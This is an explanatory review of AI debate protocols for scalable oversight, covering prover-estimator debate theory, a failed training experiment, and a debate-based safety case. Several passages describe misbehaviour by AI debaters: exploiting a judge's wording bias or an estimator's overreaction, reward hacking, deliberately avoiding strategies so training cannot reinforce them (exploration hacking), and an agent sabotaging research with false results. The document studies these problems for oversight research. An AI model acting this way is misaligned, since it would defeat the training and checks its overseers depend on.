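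Experiments on questions with known answers show how far a judge's final belief can be from the truth. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after AI debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consulting a single AI adviser. In one of the two belief groups, the adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 56.0 percent. A perfect forecast of these judges' verdicts after debate would still have been wrong about 30 percent of the time. Stronger models may make this worse, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges became less accurate because they agreed more often with stronger advisers.

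Few researchers have followed up on the proposal. The Alignment Forum's tag page *Market making (AI safety technique)* lists three posts, including the original. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) uses the name "market making" for a different arrangement, in which a program posts prices for claims and AI models trade according to their probability estimates. The final price reflects the models' combined estimate instead of a forecast of the judge's.

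### Why none of these is the chance of the event

The table shows the number an honest debater would defend under each design in the carbon tax example, if the debater could calculate it exactly.

| Source of the number | What it refers to | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect economic model | Chance that the tax would have worked | 60% |
| Stochastic doubly-efficient debate | Share of raters who would say yes | 80% |
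| Prover-estimator debate | Whether the full argument, as the judge sees it, supports yes | 100% |
| Market making | The judge's probability after hearing the arguments | 65% |

If people who distrust taxes replaced the raters and the judge, the last three numbers could all fall, even though the tax's effect would be the same. If the question resolved, a designer would eventually notice that the judge was wrong. Nobody can notice that here, so the estimates are only as good as the judge's handling of evidence.

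### A judge who contradicts himself

A prover could exploit Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol if the judge is biased. Charlie Steiner gives the example of a judge who rates negative-sounding claims as improbable. Suppose the claim is that the tax would have worked exactly as its designers forecast, with six in ten firms meeting an emissions target. The judge accepts "six in ten firms would have met the target" but rejects "four in ten firms would have missed it", although the two statements are equivalent.

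The estimator gives the claim 50 percent. The prover can call this too low and base the claim on the first wording. If the estimator predicts the judge's ruling and gives that wording 100 percent, it contradicts its earlier estimate and loses 0.5r in the consistency check. If it stays at 50 percent, it loses 0.5 when the judge rules. The prover can also call 50 percent too high and use the second wording, with the same result. Changing the first estimate does not help, because at 70 percent the prover would call the estimate too high and use the second wording to win 0.7 or 0.7r.

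The soundness theorem does not apply here, because this judge's answers make the claim true under one decomposition and false under another. The prover can exploit this without knowing anything about the tax, as long as it knows how the judge reacts to wording.

Irving's reply, that debate is a shortcut for a much fuller process, splits safety into two questions:

1. Would the full process be safe, even with small errors in it?
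2. Does training on debates produce a system that behaves like the full process with, at most, such errors?

The theorems about debate mostly concern the second question, while a systematic bias affects the first. Irving was particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use these methods to supervise AI systems doing safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that training pressure on such systems will concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

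### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob, who disputes Alice's claim, may therefore mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only with an argument that holds under any set of errors within that limit. Irving was less sure what happens when their computation is limited.

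The effect depends on how stable the argument is. Suppose the argument has five levels, with each claim decided by a majority of three subclaims. Suppose also that all the claims are true and ε is 10 percent of the 243 questions at the bottom. Bob can change 24 answers but needs to change 32 to reverse the conclusion, so Alice wins. If the argument instead requires every subclaim to be true, Bob can defeat her by changing one answer.

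This example counts errors among the questions in one argument. Irving distinguishes two broader ways to count them, either among the questions people normally receive or among the questions trained debaters bring to the judge. A judge who errs on 1 percent of ordinary questions could be wrong every time if debaters learn to steer towards that 1 percent. A designer can observe which questions debaters ask, but would still have to assume that the judge is usually right about them.

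Counting over a broad range of questions also gives Bob too much power. Questions about carbon taxes make up far less than 1 percent of what people ask, so Bob could overrule the judge on all of them, and Alice could never defend a claim on the subject. A commenter made the same point about an imaginary oracle that determines whether computer programs halt. Bob could reject every answer relevant to one program while using a tiny part of his allowance.

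Bob's list of unreliable questions would be too long to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and ask it about each question as it comes up. The procedure resets Cliff after every answer to keep the answers independent, and tests it on sampled questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff must work out in advance where the judge is likely to be wrong throughout the argument, and Irving did not know how to spread this work over the debate.

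The same commenter asked how anyone could choose ε for questions without known answers. Irving suggested comparing the judge's answers with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time. Otherwise, a designer could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This method bases ε on what the system can tolerate rather than on how often people are wrong. Irving conceded that it "isn't amazing".

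### Scoring forecasts by their consistency

A designer can also test forecasts without asking a judge about each one. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules to score AI systems on whether their answers to related questions are consistent. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and the probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both P and Q.

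Their main measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent answers. If a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, this profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Suppose a forecaster says that the carbon tax had a 60 percent chance of working and a 50 percent chance of not working. Someone betting against these answers could guarantee a profit of about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Answers of 95 and 15 percent also add up to 110, but the guaranteed profit is about 0.03 because the measure is stricter near 0 and 100 percent. The prover's reward in prover-estimator debate lacks this added strictness, so a move from 50 to 60 percent counts as much as a move from 89 to 99.

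Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions whose outcomes were known by that September. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities but weak for other rules, possibly because some rules are easier to satisfy without forecasting well. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes seven of the ten checks, but it fails both rules that multiply conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

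Researchers tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their program asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers until nobody could profit by betting on the inconsistencies between them. The adjusted answers followed the rules used for the adjustment more closely, but not other consistency rules. They were also no more accurate, even though consistency was a useful sign of a good forecaster.

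Prover-estimator debate uses consistency as a training target, but with two differences that could help. The prover looks for whichever inconsistency it can predict, so the estimator cannot prepare for a fixed list of rules. The judge's ruling also gives the last estimate a reference point outside the estimator's own numbers.

Paleka and colleagues hope that their results will extend to more capable forecasters and more distant events, and they published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency still correlates with accuracy over several years. They cannot test this on the carbon tax question, where a forecaster could be perfectly consistent and wrong without anyone finding out.

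## What happened when prover-estimator debate was trained?

The proofs show that good strategies exist for both debaters, but the debaters have to learn them in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover will answer nearly every question correctly if training reaches a certain kind of equilibrium. Guan and Hou tried to train language models to debate this way, in what they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol. Their debaters learned very little, but the experiment departed so far from the protocol that it is weak evidence about the protocol's incentives.

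### What the theory promises

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and plays the best reply. The leader therefore picks the strategy that does best against such replies. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to rock loses every round. The leader does best by committing to play each option at random a third of the time, because the follower then knows the odds but can't predict the next throw.

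In prover-estimator debate, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. Committing first does not disadvantage an honest prover, because its strategy secures the same minimum reward against every estimator. The estimator has to go second because the soundness proof constructs it as a reply to a particular prover.

The equilibrium result, Theorem 6.2, uses a single small limit, ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where the designer chooses ε. It has four conditions:

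1. The share of questions without a ρ-stable argument is no more than the limit.
2. The share of questions on which the prover cannot answer every subclaim is no more than the limit.
3. The estimator is large enough to keep η, the prover's total from small gains, down to the limit.
4. Neither debater could gain as much as the limit by changing its strategy.

The prover then answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

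To see where the 5 comes from, suppose the prover is wrong on a share γ of questions, and let α be the most that either debater could gain by changing its strategy. By the soundness theorem, some estimator would hold the prover to (1 − γ)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η, and the actual estimator does at most α worse than that. An honest prover would average at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where the 2ε covers questions that violate the first two conditions. The actual prover can fall short of this by at most α, so

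γ ≤ 2ε + ηρ<sup>d+1</sup> + 2αρ<sup>d+1</sup> < 5ε

These conditions are hard to meet. For an argument with five levels of three-way majorities, ρ<sup>6</sup> is about 11.4. To guarantee 95 percent accuracy, ε must be 0.01, which makes the limit about 0.0009. Each of the first two conditions can then fail on only about one question in 1,100, and training must continue until neither debater could gain 0.0009 per debate. If random draws shift the reward by about 0.3 per debate, detecting such a small gain takes more than half a million debates with each strategy.

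The theorem doesn't show that training will get that close. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness of Stackelberg equilibria. In their newer protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice for each debater whatever the other does, so neither has to keep adapting. They describe training towards such equilibria as "much more stable and tractable", but they have not tested this with their protocol.

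### How to train the debaters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that experiments borrowing from their protocol give the debaters different jobs. One debater should propose and defend a solution, while the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. In most earlier experiments, the debaters differed only in who spoke first.

They also recommend making uncertainty explicit. For example, after one model writes an argument, both models could read it step by step and say whether each step seems true. The experimenter could then compare the probabilities the two models assign to "true" at each step.

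They recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update. This follows from the leader-follower structure, because the extra updates keep the estimator close to its best response whenever the prover is updated.

In their forum post, Brown-Cohen and Irving add that the protocol as written may be too restrictive for a working training algorithm. They suggest that experimenters keep its main features, such as the prover's choice of target and the reward for predicting inconsistencies, and adapt the rest.

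### The experiment

Guan and Hou published their experiment in June 2026, a month before the corrected version of the theory appeared. They used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and the prover then decomposed that claim.

Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou later repeated the training with models of three and eight billion parameters. Two much stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked each final claim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

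Training ran for up to 100 iterations with the smallest model. In each iteration, the debaters held three debates on every question in a batch, and the estimator then learned to reduce its Brier score against the stronger models' verdicts. Every fifth iteration, the prover was also trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

The estimator's Brier score varied within a somewhat narrower range than it had without training, but it did not steadily improve. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. If 60 percent of the subclaims were true, an estimator that called every subclaim true would have the same accuracy.

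The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its behaviour barely differed from that of the original model, and Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have produced about the same results. With the larger models, the Brier score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

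A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model shows more basic problems. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the claim it was meant to support, and the final subclaim had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

### Is the failure structural?

Guan and Hou argue that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". In their view, the game gives debaters the right incentives, but training by small adjustments to a model's weights doesn't reliably produce the behaviour those incentives favour. They list four assumptions of the theory that did not hold: calibrated estimates, stable decompositions, debaters that respond well to each other, and reliable verdicts from the judge.

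This list shows that the experiment did not meet the theory's conditions, but it doesn't rule out that better debaters could. Guan and Hou say that small models, limited computing power and shallow debates probably contributed to the lack of learning. The runs with larger models are their only evidence about scale, and eight billion parameters is still small.

The game is also unlikely to explain the estimator's failure, because Guan and Hou trained the estimator by ordinary supervised learning, with a correct-or-incorrect label for each subclaim, rather than through the debate's rewards. The published protocol provides much less information, since the judge rules on only one claim per debate. If an estimator cannot learn to assess subclaims even with labels, the most likely explanations are that the model is too weak, the labels are too noisy or the subclaims make too little sense.

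The prover had few chances to learn because it was updated only once every five iterations, which allowed 20 updates in 100 iterations and 24 in the largest model's 120. The penalty for drifting from the original model further limited how much it changed. The prover barely changed, so it did not converge on any strategy, although Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that converge on degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

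The game also differed from the published one in several ways.

| | Published protocol | Guan and Hou's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Weaker than the debaters | Much stronger than the debaters |
| Estimator's training | Loses whatever the prover gains | Brier score on labelled subclaims |
| Prover's reward before the last round | Compares the estimator's successive estimates | Based on the judge model's verdicts |
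| Declining a bet | Prover can call an estimate about right | Not part of the described game |

The last difference affects how to interpret the prover's negative rewards. Under the published rules, a prover that calls every estimate about right never loses, so a persistently negative average would mean it was betting badly. In Guan and Hou's game, a negative average may only mean that the prover's subclaims were poor.

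The judge, gpt-5-mini, was also much stronger than the debaters, whereas debate was designed for a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates between a proposer and a critic on coding and logic tasks. The critic improved the judge's verdicts only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than trusting them. An estimator that assigns 50 percent to every claim would therefore give gpt-5-mini no useful information.

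Guan and Hou did not test obfuscation, the problem that motivated the protocol. They built no arguments with hidden flaws and kept the debates too shallow for such flaws to matter much. They describe two comparison systems, a model that answers directly and a debate over verdicts, but report no accuracy for either, or for the trained prover's final answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether prover-estimator debate works better or worse than the alternatives.

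Their plan for further work addresses most of these problems in order. It starts with final claims that a program can check, so that the verdicts are reliable. Next, they would collect coherent decompositions without any training, train an estimator on them until it is calibrated, and train a prover against that fixed estimator. They would train both debaters together only after that, and run tests of obfuscation last.

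### Debate training that worked

Other researchers have had more success with debates over verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also used a reading-comprehension task with long texts. They trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and AI judges answered more accurately after hearing the trained models debate. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy.

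*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts serve as another's reward. RLAIF risks *reward hacking*, where the model learns to get a high reward without doing the task well. The Google DeepMind team explains the set-up in a blog post of the same name. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a judge model decides whether Alice was right. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer. When the judge assessed Alice without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. Debate kept the judge accurate during training, raised Alice's peak accuracy and prevented the decline.

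Competition can also teach debaters to exploit the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge had this effect, though it also made models better at mathematical reasoning. An estimator would have less opportunity to exploit the judge because it states only numbers. The prover could still try, since it writes the claim that reaches the judge.

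These results count against the broad conclusion that training cannot find good strategies in debate games, but the successful games were much simpler than prover-estimator debate. The DeepMind critic reads a complete solution and comments on it, and no debater has to split a claim into subclaims or assign probabilities to them.

The research group Arcadia Alignment developed a way to test a debate protocol before paying for a full training run. The researchers generate 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then use a judge's scores to select the ones that training would favour, without changing the model's weights. With rebuttals, this takes about 52,500 model calls and about $500 per question.

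On coding questions, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference, although the researchers warn that their method could miss small gains.

Estimators may need frequent updates even if critics do not. A critic only has to find a flaw in a solution it can read, and a fixed critic may do this well enough. But a fixed estimator makes the same mistakes in every debate, so the prover can learn to predict them and bet against them. Arcadia Alignment plans to test protocols that split problems into subclaims, where researchers could check whether frequent updates help estimators or only waste computing power.

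### Do language models keep their estimates steady?

An estimator has to state sensible probabilities while an opponent tries to exploit them. Language models have not been good at this without special training. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports three-round debates among ten models on six policy motions. After each speech, every model privately stated its chance of winning. Since only one side can win, these probabilities should average 50 percent.

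| Opponent | Average after opening speech | Average after final speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with both told that the odds are 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| A copy, with both seeing each other's estimates | 63.5% | 74.2% |

The models grew more confident as their opponents argued back. In 61.7 percent of the debates between different models, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75 percent chance of winning. Telling the models the true odds corrected their opening estimates, but their confidence still rose during the debate.

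Prasad and Nguyen's models argued for an assigned side, so the results apply more directly to the prover than to the estimator. An overconfident prover makes bad bets. Suppose 70 percent of a class of claims are true, the estimator puts the probability at 75 percent, and the prover puts it at 83 percent. The prover bets that the estimate is too low and loses 0.05 on average. The models did not learn from such losses, so their results do not show how well calibrated a prover would be after training.

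The estimator, by contrast, must decide how to revise its probabilities when the prover presents new subclaims. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models favored their first answers too strongly, but they gave far more weight to advice that contradicted those answers than to advice that supported them.

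A prover could exploit this overreaction. Suppose an estimator gives a claim 70 percent, and the prover knows that a doubtful-sounding set of subclaims will lower the estimate to 50 percent whether or not the claim is true. Without knowing anything about the claim itself, the prover can call 70 percent too high, present those subclaims and gain 0.2 times that round's scaling factor from the consistency check. In principle, training would remove the overreaction because the estimator loses every time the prover predicts it.

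Models may also avoid certain probabilities. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. Neither ever reported less than 60 percent confidence in its answer, and both rarely reported between 65 and 80 percent. An estimator with this habit would seldom give an estimate of 70 percent, even when that was correct. Debate corrected many errors, including 577 cases in which the first speaker had been more than 90 percent confident in a wrong answer, but it also made the models much more confident in the answers they finally agreed on.

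All these models are at least a year old, and none of these experiments rewarded them for accurate probabilities. The experiments show the habits that training would have to overcome. Guan and Hou did reward their estimator for accurate probabilities, but the model was too small to show whether training can overcome these habits.

### What a safety case would need

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets. The argument has four parts:

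1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes on at most a small share of questions.
3. The share of mistakes stays small after deployment, because debate training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. The protocol would have to make honesty the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power, and Theorem 6.2 provides much of what the second part requires. The sketch also assumes that the protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable, but under the published rules the prover always answers and instability only lowers its reward. A developer would need to add a rule for withholding such answers.

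Guan and Hou's experiment bears on the first part, for which the evidence is thin. Buhl and colleagues point out that a computer can quickly solve Stackelberg games that are small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is far too large for that. They suggest looking for diminishing returns from training and checking that the outputs seem reasonable. Guan and Hou's prover would have passed the first check because its reward was flat throughout training. Only its incoherent subclaims showed that it was nowhere near an equilibrium.

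A capable model could also deliberately stop improving through *exploration hacking*, in which a debater avoids certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing the prover for this by freezing it and continuing to train the estimator against it. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, the prover was probably already playing well. They do not yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. In the forum version of the sketch, UK AISI, the British government institute where they worked, adds that doing so will probably require new techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

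The safety case also needs a reliable judge. Buhl and colleagues would train a model to imitate human judgements, then check both the imitation and the people it imitates for systematic errors. Guan and Hou skipped this step because they expected anyone with basic reading skills to answer their questions easily. That was reasonable for a first test, but Buhl and colleagues expect this step to be one of the hardest.

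### What would a convincing experiment look like?

Barnes prefers a high standard of success to beating a baseline because it takes fewer debates to test. If judges reach the right answer in 59 debates out of 59, an experimenter can be 95 percent confident that they are right more than 95 percent of the time. Showing that a protocol raises accuracy from 60 to 65 percent would take over 1,100 debates each for the protocol and the baseline. Irving told Pfau that Barnes's original experiments had held to this high standard, unlike some that followed.

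Irving wants experiments that test obfuscation, which requires the experimenters to know where the flaw is while the debaters do not. In the primality example, experimenters can arrange this by multiplying two large primes themselves, so they know which interval contains a factor, and telling both debaters that the product is composite. If the theory is right, a trained estimator should hold a prover that defends "prime" to an average reward near zero. On other questions, a prover with a correct, stable argument should earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. Guan and Hou did not measure either reward.

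Pfau is more interested in questions without a checkable answer, such as which experiment a researcher should run next to test a debate protocol. Pfau expects language models to apply much of what they learn from checkable problems to these questions, even without debate. The practical value of debate then depends on the resources needed to make the models' answers to such questions more reliable.
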